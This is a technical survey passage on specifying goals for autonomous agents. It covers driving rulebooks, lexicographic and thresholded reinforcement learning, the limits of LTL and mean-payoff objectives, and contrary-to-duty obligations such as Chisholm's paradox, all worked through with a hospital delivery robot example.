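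To steer a car, a planner also has to find the best trajectory under the rulebook. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) require every pair of rules to be either ranked or equal. Their controller first tries to satisfy all the rules within the limits of the car's brakes and steering. If this is impossible, it relaxes rules according to their priority, and by as little as possible. They also use the method to assess other drivers, failing a trajectory if the controller can find one that violates the rules less, given their priorities.

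### Testing a rulebook against human judgment

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a driving benchmark around rulebooks. They formalised 19 objectives from earlier research, mostly as signal temporal logic formulas with violation scores, and sorted them into seven groups.

- Safety-critical rules concern direct threats to the safety of road users, such as collisions.
- Road compliance rules cover the structure of the road, such as staying on the correct side.
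- Safety-enhancing rules make traffic safer and smoother, although breaking one may not cause immediate danger.
- Precautionary measures reduce risks that the car can foresee.
- Social interpretability rules make the car's behaviour predictable to others.
- The progress rule requires the car to reach its destination.
- Passenger comfort rules limit jerks and acceleration.

A "hierarchical rulebook" ranks whole groups of rules. This makes the order manageable, since there are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules individually. It also lets designers adapt the order to the situation. For example, they can rank progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, so that it can drive against traffic.

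A natural violation score for leaving the road is the area of the car outside the drivable region, but this area stops increasing once the whole car is off the road. Chang and colleagues therefore added the square of the car's distance from the drivable region to the score.

They compared the rulebook with human judgments from Reasonable Crowd, an existing dataset of 92 driving scenarios. For each scenario, people had compared pairs of possible trajectories and said which they preferred. The rulebook put safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability and precautionary measures.

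| Model | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical rulebook | 80.9% |
| Hierarchical rulebook with tuned parameters | 81.8% |
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

The basic rulebook is within 2.5 percentage points of every other model, and the reported spreads are 1.8 to 2.8 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The result is still encouraging because the basic rulebook was not fitted to these judgments and is easier to inspect than a random forest. People also disagree with each other, and the median annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time.

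However, the dataset did not allow Chang and colleagues to test the progress and comfort rules. They argue that including them would not have reduced the agreement, because these rules have the lowest priority. But without them, the test gives little evidence about whether people put progress and comfort last, or would accept a slightly smaller safety margin to avoid a long delay.

When the researchers chose a separate group order for each scenario, keeping safety-critical rules first, agreement rose to 86.0%. Some of this gain may be overfitting, since they chose each order to match the judgments about that scenario, but one case suggests a cause other than overfitting. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the default order favoured a sudden lane change to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to keep its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people consider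 who caused the lack of space, a factor the clearance rules leave out.

Small changes to a rule's definition also affected the results, so a correct priority order is not enough on its own. Requiring only the centre of the car, instead of its whole body, to stay on the correct side of the road changed 69 of the rulebook's preferences and reduced agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%.

The benchmark has 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. Chang and colleagues measure how badly a car breaks the rulebook by adding up the weights of all the rules it violates. A rule with m rules below it has a weight of 2^m. They tested two driving agents in simulation: a rule-based planner that follows a given path and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. A search algorithm tried 30 variations of each scenario, looking for failures. The table gives the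 resulting error values on a scale from 0 (no violations) to 1 (every rule violated).

| Scenarios | Agent | Average error value | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% |
| Common, vehicles only | Trained | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Trained | 0.161 | 97.7% |
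| Near-accidents, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | Trained | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accidents, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% |
| Near-accidents, with vulnerable road users | Trained | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The rule-based planner did better in common traffic and much worse in near-accidents. The percentages do not measure how dangerous the agents would be on the road, because the algorithm searched for failures and even minor violations counted. Neither agent represents the best current driving systems, and Chang and colleagues leave tests of more advanced agents to future work.

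### Why powers of two are still weights

Chang and colleagues illustrate the error value with a four-rule rulebook. "No collision" has a weight of 8, the next rule 4, and the two clearance rules at the bottom 1 each. A car that collides and also passes too close on the right gets an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. Violating all three lower rules gives only 6, so any trace with a collision scores worse than any trace without one. On single traces, the weights reproduce the strict priority of the collision rule.

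The weights do not reproduce the strict priority for policies. Suppose one policy has a 10% risk of a collision, which has a weight of 8, and otherwise breaks no rules, while another never has a collision but always violates one clearance rule, which has a weight of 1. Their expected error values are 0.8 and 1, so a planner that minimises the expected error value chooses the first policy. It will accept any collision risk below 12.5% to avoid a certain violation of the clearance rule, and any risk below 50% to avoid a certain violation of the rule with a weight of 4, though a strict priority would permit neither trade.

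Longer lists do not solve the problem, because each rule still has only twice the weight of the one directly below it. If 19 rules stand in a single line, the top rule has a weight of 262,144 and the bottom rule a weight of 1, so the planner accepts only a tiny risk of breaking the top rule to avoid breaking the bottom one. But if "do not hit pedestrians" ranks directly above "do not hit vehicles", the planner chooses a 49% chance of hitting a pedestrian over a certain collision with a vehicle.

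Chang and colleagues evaluate runs with error values, each of which describes a single trace. Averages of these values over many runs still contain the same exchange rates. In the four-rule example, a car that collides in one run out of eight and otherwise drives perfectly has the same average as a car that always passes slightly too close.

To keep the priority strict, a planner has to calculate a separate probability for each rule and compare those probabilities lexicographically. It cannot combine the rules into one number per trace and then average over traces. The error value also records only whether the car violates a rule, so a light bump at walking speed counts the same as a fatal crash.

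### Learning from an ordered list

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues apply this kind of comparison to ω-regular objectives. These are the properties of infinite traces that finite automata can check, and they include all LTL formulas. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first objective. It then maximises the probability of satisfying the second among the policies that achieve the first maximum, and so on. The hospital could list G ¬h, F d and G ¬w. The last item on such a list can also be a long-run average reward, as in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025).

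*Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* translates ordered objectives into a single numerical reward, such that maximising the reward also achieves the objectives in their order of priority. This works even though no single number can represent a strict priority, because the translation only has to find the best policies in a given finite environment. Suppose every deterministic policy the robot could use has either the lowest possible collision risk or a risk at least 0.001 higher. A weight just above 1,000 on safety is then enough, because no improvement in the probability of delivery can make up for the extra risk. The required weight depends on the environment, so a new corridor could make this weight too small.

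A learning agent can also keep the objectives separate. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the agent estimates the long-run value of each action under each reward. In any state, it keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best value for the first reward. From these, it keeps the ones within τ of the best value for the second reward, and continues down the list. If three actions have safety values of 0.990, 0.985 and 0.950 and τ is 0.01, the agent drops the third action and chooses between the other two by their chance of delivery.

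The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are noisy and almost never tie exactly. Without it, random errors in the safety estimates would decide most choices and the other goals would hardly count. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. Designers usually cannot know this difference in advance.

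For larger tolerances τ, the proof guarantees only that the eventual loss on each of the top two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound can be large because small concessions at each step can add up. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 1, which guarantees nothing if the top reward is a probability of staying safe, since a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

In a second family of algorithms, the agent improves the second reward as long as the first does not fall by more than a small amount. The algorithm enforces this limit by putting a weight on the first reward and raising that weight when the reward falls too low. Each update thus uses a weighted sum of the rewards, but the designer does not have to choose the weights, because the algorithm adjusts them to reach the priority the designer has set.

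Neither family is safe during training. The first requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that cause collisions, so a hospital would want to train it in a simulator.

### The price of an absolute priority

Under a strict priority, the smallest gain in the top goal outweighs any loss in the goals below it. Shakerinava and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when the goals cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

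The hospital robot example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the robot can follow one of three policies, with these results over 100,000 shifts with one delivery each.

| Policy | Collisions | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | 90,000 |
| Hasty | 9 | 91,000 |

If avoiding collisions has strict priority, the robot stays in the dock and gives up 90,000 deliveries to prevent one collision. Almost any moving robot risks a collision, so the lower-priority goals would hardly ever matter. The hospital could redefine a collision to exclude harmless contact, but a small risk of serious injury would remain.

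Designers can soften a strict priority with a threshold or with slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates both with a journey. A threshold sets a fixed standard that is good enough, such as arriving within 30 minutes. Slack sets how far a result may fall short of the best possible one, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest route. In both cases, the agent can use the remaining freedom to pursue the next goal.

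In the hospital, where the lowest possible risk is zero, a threshold of 5 collisions per 100,000 shifts and a slack of 5 have the same effect. If the robot has to follow one of the three policies, it chooses the careful one under either approach. The two approaches differ if building work raises the lowest possible risk to 20. A robot with the threshold then cannot meet it, so it minimises collisions however badly this affects its deliveries. A robot with the slack may accept up to 25 collisions.

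Slack lets the robot leave the dock, but within the limit, the smallest gain in a lower goal now outweighs any loss in the top one. With a slack of 10, the robot chooses the hasty policy and causes eight more collisions for 1,000 more deliveries, or one extra collision for every 125 extra deliveries. Yet the hospital would give up tens of thousands of deliveries to avoid exceeding the limit by one collision.

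Weights also return in a less obvious form if the robot can choose among the three policies at random. With a slack of 5, it does best to divide its shifts equally between the careful and hasty policies, which gives 5 collisions and 90,500 deliveries. It then accepts one more collision for every 125 extra deliveries. With a slack below 1, it divides its time between the dock and the careful policy, and the rate is one collision for every 90,000 deliveries. Once the designer has chosen how much safety the robot may give up, the environment determines the exchange rate.

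For this robot, an explicit weight would be easier to get right. The careful policy is best if the manager counts each collision as equivalent to 10,000 deliveries, and any weight between 125 and 90,000 gives the same result. But if random choices are allowed, only a slack of exactly 1 produces the careful policy every time. Slack is easier to justify when the limit is set independently, for example by a legal standard for acceptable risk.

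Slack can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose the robot must choose between policy A, with 1 collision and 80,000 deliveries, policy B, with 5 and 85,000, and policy C, with 9 and 90,000. With a slack of 5 collisions, B beats A and C beats B in direct comparisons, because each pair differs by only 4 collisions and the winner makes more deliveries. But A beats C, because they differ by 8 collisions, so the preferences are not transitive. Measuring the slack from the available policy with the fewest collisions avoids this problem. Only B is within 5 collisions of A, and it makes more deliveries, so the robot chooses B. But if A then becomes unavailable, the robot switches to C, even though it was not using A.

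Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, an early method that several later systems adapted, compares each action's estimated value with a threshold in every state. Tercan and Prabhu show how it fails in a small maze where the main goal is to reach an exit and the secondary goal is to avoid bad tiles. The agent earns its main reward only at the exit. With discounting, actions taken further from the exit have values below the threshold, so the agent pursues only the main goal there and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that keeps the exit reachable has the same value, so the agent has no reason to move toward it.

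The error comes from applying a standard for the whole journey to each step. Tercan and Prabhu therefore adjust the policy as a whole. Their algorithm improves the most important goal that has not yet reached its threshold, and avoids changes that would harm the goals ranked above it. It can solve problems that the older method cannot, but not yet reliably. In their maze experiments, it found policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 7 of 10 training runs on one task and 4 of 10 on another.

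They also describe how to use existing methods for constrained MDPs. The planner first checks whether any policy meets the threshold for the most important goal, then adds the other thresholds in order of priority until no policy meets them all. Slack has been harder to combine with guarantees. Kyle Wray and co-authors proved that their planning method converges if the slack is small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu note that such limits are usually too tight to express what users want. Luis Pineda and co-authors later ignored the limits and found the method still useful in practice, although the guarantee no longer applied.

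## Goals with no point of completion

Some goals have no point at which the agent has done enough. The hospital may want its robot to make as many deliveries as possible, make them as often as possible, or keep getting faster.

Each bounded version of such a goal is an ordinary LTL formula. "At least three deliveries" is F(d ∧ X F(d ∧ X F d)), and each further delivery adds another layer. But a robot that has satisfied this formula has no reason to make a fourth delivery, and a formula for three hundred only delays the point at which it can stop. The formulas for one delivery, two deliveries and so on form an infinite list, in which each formula implies the ones before it. This list ranks traces by their number of deliveries, but it can't separate traces with infinitely many deliveries, because they all satisfy every formula on it. Taken together, the formulas are equivalent to G F d, "deliver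 again and again forever".

G F d doesn't express "as often as possible" either. Suppose each step lasts one minute, and one robot delivers every hour while another delivers at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. G F d is true of both traces, but in the first year the first robot makes 8,760 deliveries and the second makes 20. The second then waits 364 days before its next delivery.

### A Boolean property that LTL cannot express

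A single formula cannot rank traces by how often the robot delivers, because it gives only two ranks. LTL also cannot express some open-ended goals for which two ranks are enough. For example, the hospital may want the robot to spend at least half its time on deliveries in the long run. Each trace either meets this condition or does not, but no LTL formula can express it.

The proof labels each step a if the robot spends it on deliveries and b otherwise. The long-run share of a's is the limit of their share among the first N steps as N grows. If that share never settles, the long-run share is the lowest level it keeps returning to, called the limit inferior (lim inf). The proof uses Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if they can read it while passing through an accepting state infinitely often.

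1. Suppose that a Büchi automaton with n states accepts exactly the traces in which the long-run share of a's is at least one half. Choose a number k larger than n.
2. The trace that repeats k a's followed by k b's forever has a share of exactly one half, so the automaton accepts it.
3. While it reads a block of k b's, the automaton passes through k + 1 states, counting the one in which it starts. It has only n states, so it visits at least one of them twice. The b's between the two visits take it around a loop.
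4. Now repeat that loop once more in every block of b's. The automaton can follow its old route with the extra loops added. It still passes through an accepting state infinitely often, so it accepts the new trace.
5. Every block of b's is now at least one step longer, while every block of a's still has k steps. The long-run share of a's is therefore at most k/(2k + 1), which is less than one half. The automaton has accepted a trace that it should reject.

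No such automaton can exist, so the property is not ω-regular. Because every LTL formula translates into a Büchi automaton, no LTL formula expresses it. With nine states and k = 10, for example, the automaton wrongly accepts a trace with a share of at most 10/21, or about 48%. Adding states brings this share closer to one half, but the automaton still accepts a trace it should reject.

To judge the share, a machine has to track how far the a's are ahead of the b's, and that lead can grow without limit. A finite automaton doesn't have enough memory to do this, although it could check the earlier condition about even positions, which LTL could not express. If every shift lasts exactly 480 steps, the lead is limited, so a finite automaton can track it and a very long LTL formula can express the condition.

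In a trace with one a, two b's, four a's, eight b's and so on, the share of a's so far swings between about one third and two thirds forever. *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018) proves that a finite automaton cannot even check whether the share settles down.

The limit also depends on which averages are possible. In *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) study deterministic automata that attach a number to each transition and average them over the trace. They prove that the set of traces whose average reaches a threshold is ω-regular if the threshold is isolated, meaning that no trace has an average close to it. Suppose the robot must commit on its first day to one of two schedules, the first spending 40% of its time on deliveries and the second 70%. "At least half" then means only that it chose the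 second schedule, which a formula can express. If the robot can mix the two schedules freely, every share between 40% and 70% is possible, so the threshold is no longer isolated.

LTL cannot express "keep improving" for a related reason. Suppose each round of deliveries should be larger than the one before. If the automaton for an LTL formula accepts any trace, it also accepts one that ends in a repeating cycle, because the stretch between two visits to the same accepting state can repeat forever. Rounds cannot keep growing in a repeating cycle, so any LTL formula that is true of an ever-improving trace is also true of one in which the improvement stops. If a round can never exceed 40 deliveries, the designer can define a proposition for each possible size and require that no round be smaller than the last, but the robot may then repeat the same number of deliveries forever.

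### What averages and discounted sums ignore

The usual replacement for an open-ended formula is a reward for each delivery and a rule for combining the rewards. The mean payoff is the long-run average reward per step. If r_t is the reward at step t,

mean payoff = lim inf, as N → ∞, of (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(N−1)) / N

The main alternative is the discounted sum from the earlier examples. The table gives both measures for five delivery schedules, with a reward of 1 per delivery and γ = 0.99 per minute.

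| Deliveries | G F d | In the first year | Mean payoff | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | true | 8,760 | 1/60 | 1.21 |
| At minutes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | true | 724 | 0 | 8.34 |
| At minutes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | true | 20 | 0 | 6.31 |
| None for ten years, then every hour | true | 0 | 1/60 | almost 0 |
| Every half hour for one day, then none | false | 48 | 0 | 2.84 |

Nothing that happens in a finite period affects the mean payoff, so the robot that does nothing for ten years gets the same score as the one that delivers every hour from the start. Events that become rarer and rarer don't affect it either. The second, third and fifth schedules all get 0, although two of those robots deliver forever and the other stops after a day. For the same reason, a penalty for entering the quiet ward doesn't change the mean payoff if the robot enters at minutes 1, 2, 4, 8 and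 so on.

The discounted sum gives almost no weight to the far future. With γ = 0.99, all the deliveries after the first day together add less than 0.0001, so a robot that wears itself out within a day scores higher than one that delivers every hour forever. To reverse this, the designer would need a discount factor above about 0.9995, or higher still if the first robot lasted a week. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* points out that the required value depends on how the environment works, which a learning agent does not know in advance, and that most algorithms become less stable as the factor approaches 1.

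The mean payoffs of two rewards also do not always sum to the mean payoff of the combined reward. In the trace whose blocks double in length, every step is an a or a b, yet the long-run share of each is one third. If each a and each b earns a reward of 1, the two mean payoffs sum to two thirds, but the mean payoff of the combined reward is 1. A designer who wants to weigh two long-run goals against each other therefore has to choose whether to add the rewards before or after averaging. The choice makes no difference if the robot settles into a steady routine.

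### Averages inside temporal logic

A designer can add statements about averages to LTL instead of replacing the formula with a reward. *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2011) studies two kinds of average. A long-run average covers the whole infinite trace, and a running average covers the steps from the start to the present.

With long-run averages, the hospital could write

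G(w → F n) ∧ LimInfAvg(d) ≥ 1/60

which requires the robot to follow every entry with a notification and to average at least one delivery an hour. Boker and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a finite system model satisfies any formula of this kind. The long-run average is the same from whichever moment one starts counting, so the algorithm can separate the conditions on averages from the temporal part. It translates the temporal part into an automaton and combines this with the system model. Then it looks for a group of states, all reachable from one another, whose cycles can produce the required averages and which includes an accepting state. That state need not lie on any of those cycles. The system can make detours to it at ever longer intervals, which leaves the averages unchanged. The blind spot of the mean payoff is what makes the algorithm work.

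Running averages make the problem undecidable, even if the only numbers are averages of true-or-false statements. The proof again uses two-counter machines. The system raises the first counter by one by taking two steps in which a proposition p is true, and lowers it by one by taking two steps in which p is false. Every other operation makes p true once and false once, so the counter is at zero exactly when the running average of p is one half. A second proposition tracks the second counter in the same way. A formula that compares both averages with one half at every moment can therefore check the machine's whole computation.

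This result matters more for planning than for checking. Boker and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide whether, at every moment of every trace, a system's output so far is at least 95% correct and its energy is at or above zero. It can also check limits on the average waiting time between a request and the response. A planner must instead find one trace that meets its conditions at every moment. When those conditions combine several running averages, no algorithm can always tell whether such a trace exists.

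Another approach makes the average the formula's own satisfaction value. *Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) lets formulas take averages over the long run or up to the moment when an "until" ends. The paper proves that no algorithm can compute the resulting values in general, or even approximate them. Tolerating a small error had made formulas with averages manageable under discounting, because events far enough ahead hardly affect the value, but a long-run average has no such cut-off.

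Finite traces do not solve the problem either. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* adds statements such as "p has been true at most positions so far" to LTLf. Even for very small fragments of the logic, no algorithm can then decide whether a formula is satisfiable or whether a system satisfies it.

### First the condition, then the average

A learning agent can also treat a temporal formula and an open-ended goal, such as a high average payoff, as separate objectives in lexicographic order, with the formula first. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, by Kazemi, Perez and co-authors, presents a method in which the agent maximises the probability of satisfying a temporal condition, then maximises the mean payoff among the policies that achieve that maximum.

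The method accepts only absolute liveness conditions. If a trace satisfies such a condition, it still does after any finite sequence of steps is added to its beginning. F d and G F d qualify, but G ¬w does not, because one entry into the ward violates it permanently. The designer can replace G ¬w with F G ¬w, which requires the robot to stay out from some point on, but this allows any entry before then. Weakening a rule against collisions in the same way would defeat most of its purpose.

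The restriction exists because the agent learns in one continuous run and is never reset after a mistake, so every mistake must be recoverable. For the same reason, the main version of the method requires that the agent be able to reach every state of the environment from every other. In such an environment, the highest achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness condition is always 0 or 1.

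Kazemi and colleagues combine the two goals in a reward machine with two modes. In the first mode, the agent collects its ordinary rewards. At each step, with a small probability β, the machine switches to the second mode, where the agent loses reward at every step until the condition's automaton makes an accepting transition, which for G F d happens when the robot delivers. The machine then returns to the first mode. The agent can also reset the automaton or leave the second mode early, but either action incurs a large penalty.

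They prove a guarantee for policies that are optimal for the reward machine and base their choices only on the current state of the environment and the machine. For any margin ε > 0, if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough, every such policy satisfies the condition with the highest possible probability and has a mean payoff within ε of the best achievable. How small β has to be depends on the environment, so a designer who does not know the environment has to find a suitable value by trial.

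The margin is needed because the best policy may require unlimited memory. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step in its charging dock and nothing for deliveries, and the condition is G F d. If it stays in the dock for k steps, makes a delivery that takes two steps and repeats this forever, its mean payoff is k/(k + 2). With k = 198, that is 0.99. To reach a mean payoff of 1, the robot has to keep increasing k, so its deliveries become ever rarer. Kazemi and colleagues show how to reach the exact optimum by lowering β towards zero over time.

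This optimum would be absurd for the hospital, because the robot would satisfy G F d with certainty but practically stop delivering. Giving the formula priority over the reward guarantees that deliveries never end, but only the reward determines how frequent they are, so a hospital that wants frequent deliveries has to reward them.

In the experiments that combined both goals, the learned policies satisfied the condition with probability 1 in all seven test environments. The mean payoff was 0.999 in the first environment, where the optimum was 1, and ranged from −0.100 to 0.004 in the other six, where the optimum was 0. Two results were slightly above the optimum, presumably because the figures are estimates from a limited number of steps. The environments had only 2 to 28 states, and the researchers tuned the settings by hand. They did not compare the combined method with any alternative.

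They did compare the simpler version, which has a temporal condition but no second goal, with two earlier methods based on discounting. They tried 200 random settings for each method in each environment and trained the agent for 10 million steps without resets. In many of the environments, the earlier methods failed under every setting, while the new one always succeeded under some. With resets, the earlier methods also learned successful policies, in some cases faster.

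Conditions such as G F d may also be harder to learn than average rewards. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) finds that the agent has to identify which regions of the environment it can stay in forever, a statistical problem that does not arise with average rewards alone.

### Setting a sufficient level

A designer could avoid these difficulties by deciding how much is enough. If the hospital needs the next delivery never to be more than an hour away, an ordinary LTL formula expresses this:

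G(d ∨ X d ∨ X X d ∨ … ∨ X⁶⁰ d)

The formula lists every permitted wait, from 0 to 60 minutes. Of the five schedules in the table, only the hourly one satisfies it. G F d, the mean payoff and the discounted sum all failed to rank that schedule above the other four. The formula also leaves the robot free to spend the rest of its time on other goals. By contrast, a robot that maximises deliveries will accept any amount of noise to make one more delivery, unless its objective also includes noise.

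The designer can set a level for an average too. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) studies formulas that require a group of agents to have one joint strategy that guarantees both a temporal condition and minimum mean payoffs, whatever the other agents do. In his example, two warehouse robots together carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay, and other traffic sometimes blocks them. Each delivery adds 4 to the payoff of the production line that the bay serves, and each blockage subtracts 1 from the payoff of both lines. The robots must serve both bays infinitely often.

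If the traffic blocks them at every opportunity, alternating between the bays produces a six-step cycle in which each line gains 4 and loses 2, so each has a mean payoff of 1/3. Najib proves that no strategy can guarantee both lines more than 1/3. Always serving the left bay would give the left line 1 and the right line −1/3, and would violate the temporal condition. The robots therefore need some memory, but one bit is enough to record which bay they served last.

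To choose a good level, a designer also has to know what is achievable and how much memory it requires. In the example, no strategy can guarantee 0.34 per line, while one that meets a demand for 0.2 may leave much of the possible service unused. Najib proves that finite memory is enough for any level strictly below the best achievable one, but the memory required can grow in proportion to the level's denominator. A controller for 333/1000 may therefore need to be much larger than one for 3/10.

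Whatever the level, the robot has no reason to exceed it. With the hourly formula, a delivery every ten minutes is no better than one every hour. And like any other formula, it gives no guidance if building work makes the level impossible to reach.

Whether these losses matter depends on why the hospital wants more deliveries. If it has a fixed number of orders each day, "as many deliveries as possible" probably means that every patient gets the medicine on time, and a formula with a deadline for each order fully expresses that. If faster delivery always helps patients, even slightly, any fixed level leaves out something the hospital values. The hospital can then require the hourly level first and reward faster deliveries beyond it, provided it also decides how much extra noise it will accept for a faster delivery.

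## Duties that apply after a violation

Some duties apply only to someone who has already broken a rule. A person who hurts a friend should apologise, and a borrower who returns a book late must pay a fine. Philosophers call such a duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that these obligations are needed because most people sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do next still matters. The hospital robot, for example, must not enter the quiet ward, but if it does, it must notify a nurse.

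### How LTL loses the duty to notify

The two rules translate into LTL as G ¬w and G(w → F n). But G ¬w already entails G(w → F n).

1. Suppose a trace satisfies G ¬w, so that w is false at every position.
2. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so w → F n is true at every position.
3. The trace therefore also satisfies G(w → F n).

The conjunction G ¬w ∧ G(w → F n) is thus equivalent to G ¬w, so the duty to notify adds nothing. The proof works with any formula in place of F n, so G ¬w also entails that if the robot enters, it tells nobody, and that if it enters, it sets off the fire alarm. Dropping G ¬w and keeping only G(w → F n) doesn't help, because entering and then notifying a nurse (t2) becomes as good as never entering (t1).

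A designer might mention the violation explicitly with the rule "if the ban is in force and the robot is in the ward, it must notify a nurse". If G ¬w represents the ban, the rule becomes (G ¬w ∧ w) → F n. Governatori points out that the condition of this formula is a contradiction, because "always" includes the present moment. A real ban stays in force after somebody breaks it, but G ¬w only describes what the robot does, so a single entry makes it false.

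The loss affects how the robot behaves. Suppose its wheels sometimes slip, so that on each round it has a 5% chance of drifting into the ward, whatever it does. If it always delivers, it satisfies F d ∧ G ¬w with probability 0.95, whether it notifies a nurse after every accident or never does. Once the robot is in the ward, the automaton is in *breached* and every continuation has a value of zero, so the robot gains nothing by notifying anyone or even by completing the delivery. If the designer breaks ties by saving battery power, the robot will not send the message. Reward monitors that hold the reward constant after a safety violation have the same effect.

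### Chisholm's paradox

Philosophers working on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, encountered this problem more than a decade before Pnueli proposed LTL for programs. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, has an operator O, read as "it ought to be that". O p is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where everything is as it ought to be. The system assumes that at least one ideal world exists, so O p and O ¬p can never both be true.

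In 1963, Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need his help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the most natural translation of Chisholm's four sentences about Jones, where g means that Jones goes and t means that he tells his neighbours he is coming.

| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O g |
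| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O ¬t |
| He does not go. | ¬g |

The sentences seem consistent and logically independent, but their translations contradict each other. Jones goes in every ideal world, and in each of them he tells his neighbours if he goes, so O t is true. In the actual world he does not go, so O ¬t is also true.

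The translation places O differently in the two conditionals, but placing it the same way in both would make one of them redundant. If O governs the whole conditional in both, the rule for staying at home becomes O(¬g → ¬t), which follows from O g because Jones goes in every ideal world. This is the same argument as the LTL proof, with ideal worlds in place of positions in a trace. If O governs only the "then" part in both, the rule for going becomes g → O t, which follows from the fact that Jones does not go.

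Another option is to drop the assumption that duties never conflict, but a single conflict would then make everything obligatory in systems of this type, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The "pragmatic oddity" would also remain. Standard deontic logic combines separate duties into one, so it implies that someone who breaks a promise ought to both keep it and apologise for breaking it. Likewise, it implies that a robot that has entered the ward ought to both stay out and report that it went in.

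Forrester (1984) published a shorter puzzle about gentle murder. Nobody may commit murder, but anyone who does ought to do it gently. Suppose a man commits murder. He then ought to murder gently. In standard deontic logic, if an act is obligatory, so is anything it entails. Nobody can murder gently without murdering, so the man ought to murder, which contradicts the ban.

### The best of the remaining worlds

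Bengt Hansson's solution, from 1969, was to evaluate a conditional duty only in the worlds where its condition holds. He used a dyadic obligation, which relates two statements:

O(q/p) is true if and only if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds.

An unconditional duty O q is then true if q holds in the best worlds. For the hospital robot, each trace can serve as a world. The manager ranks t1 first, so the robot ought to stay out of the ward. The robot enters the ward in t2, t3 and t5. She ranks t2 highest of these, so if the robot enters, it ought to notify a nurse. Neither duty follows from the other. If she ranked t3 above t2 but still put t1 first, the robot ought still to stay out, but if it entered, it ought to notify nobody.

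Some rankings have no best world, as in the earlier example of a robot that should recharge at some point but as late as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the definition for such cases, in which O(q/p) is true if there is a world where p and q both hold, and q holds in every p-world at least as good as that world. Under this version, the robot ought to wait at least 100 steps, because it waits that long in some trace and in every trace at least as good as that one.

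Hansson's definition avoids Chisholm's contradiction by restricting which duties follow from facts. Factual detachment is the step from "p" and "if p, it ought to be that q" to "it ought to be that q". Deontic detachment replaces the premise "p" with "it ought to be that p". Using both without restriction implies that Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to.

Under Hansson's definition, the robot's entry and the duty O(n/w) do not imply O n, since in the best traces overall the robot has nothing to report. Critics reasonably ask what use a conditional duty is if it never becomes unconditional. The common answer is to allow factual detachment once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. A robot that has entered the ward cannot undo this, so it ought to notify a nurse, while one that only plans to enter this afternoon ought to stay out because it can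 still change its plan.

Prakken and Sergot also use a dyadic operator and treat its condition as a settled context. This helps with a common objection to Hansson's definition, which is that it makes "given that you murder, you ought to murder" true, since every best world with a murder contains a murder. If the murder is settled, nobody can violate this duty, so it makes no practical difference. The duty to murder gently still makes a difference, because it ranks gentle murders above the others.

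Mott (1973) writes in *On Chisholm's paradox* that what people ought to do depends on "the best world we can 'get to' from this world". A planning robot applies much the same idea when it compares only the traces that continue its history so far. But to prefer t2 to t3 after an entry, it needs a ranking of the traces that break the ban, and G ¬w does not provide one.

### When timing helps

Another repair attaches a time to each duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and who will see the friend again on Saturday. As of Monday, they ought not to apologise on Saturday, because they ought to keep the promise and will then have nothing to apologise for. By Friday evening they have broken the promise, so they now ought to apologise on Saturday. The two duties conflict, but they never apply at the same time.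 This works for the hospital robot too, since it notifies a nurse only after it has entered the ward.

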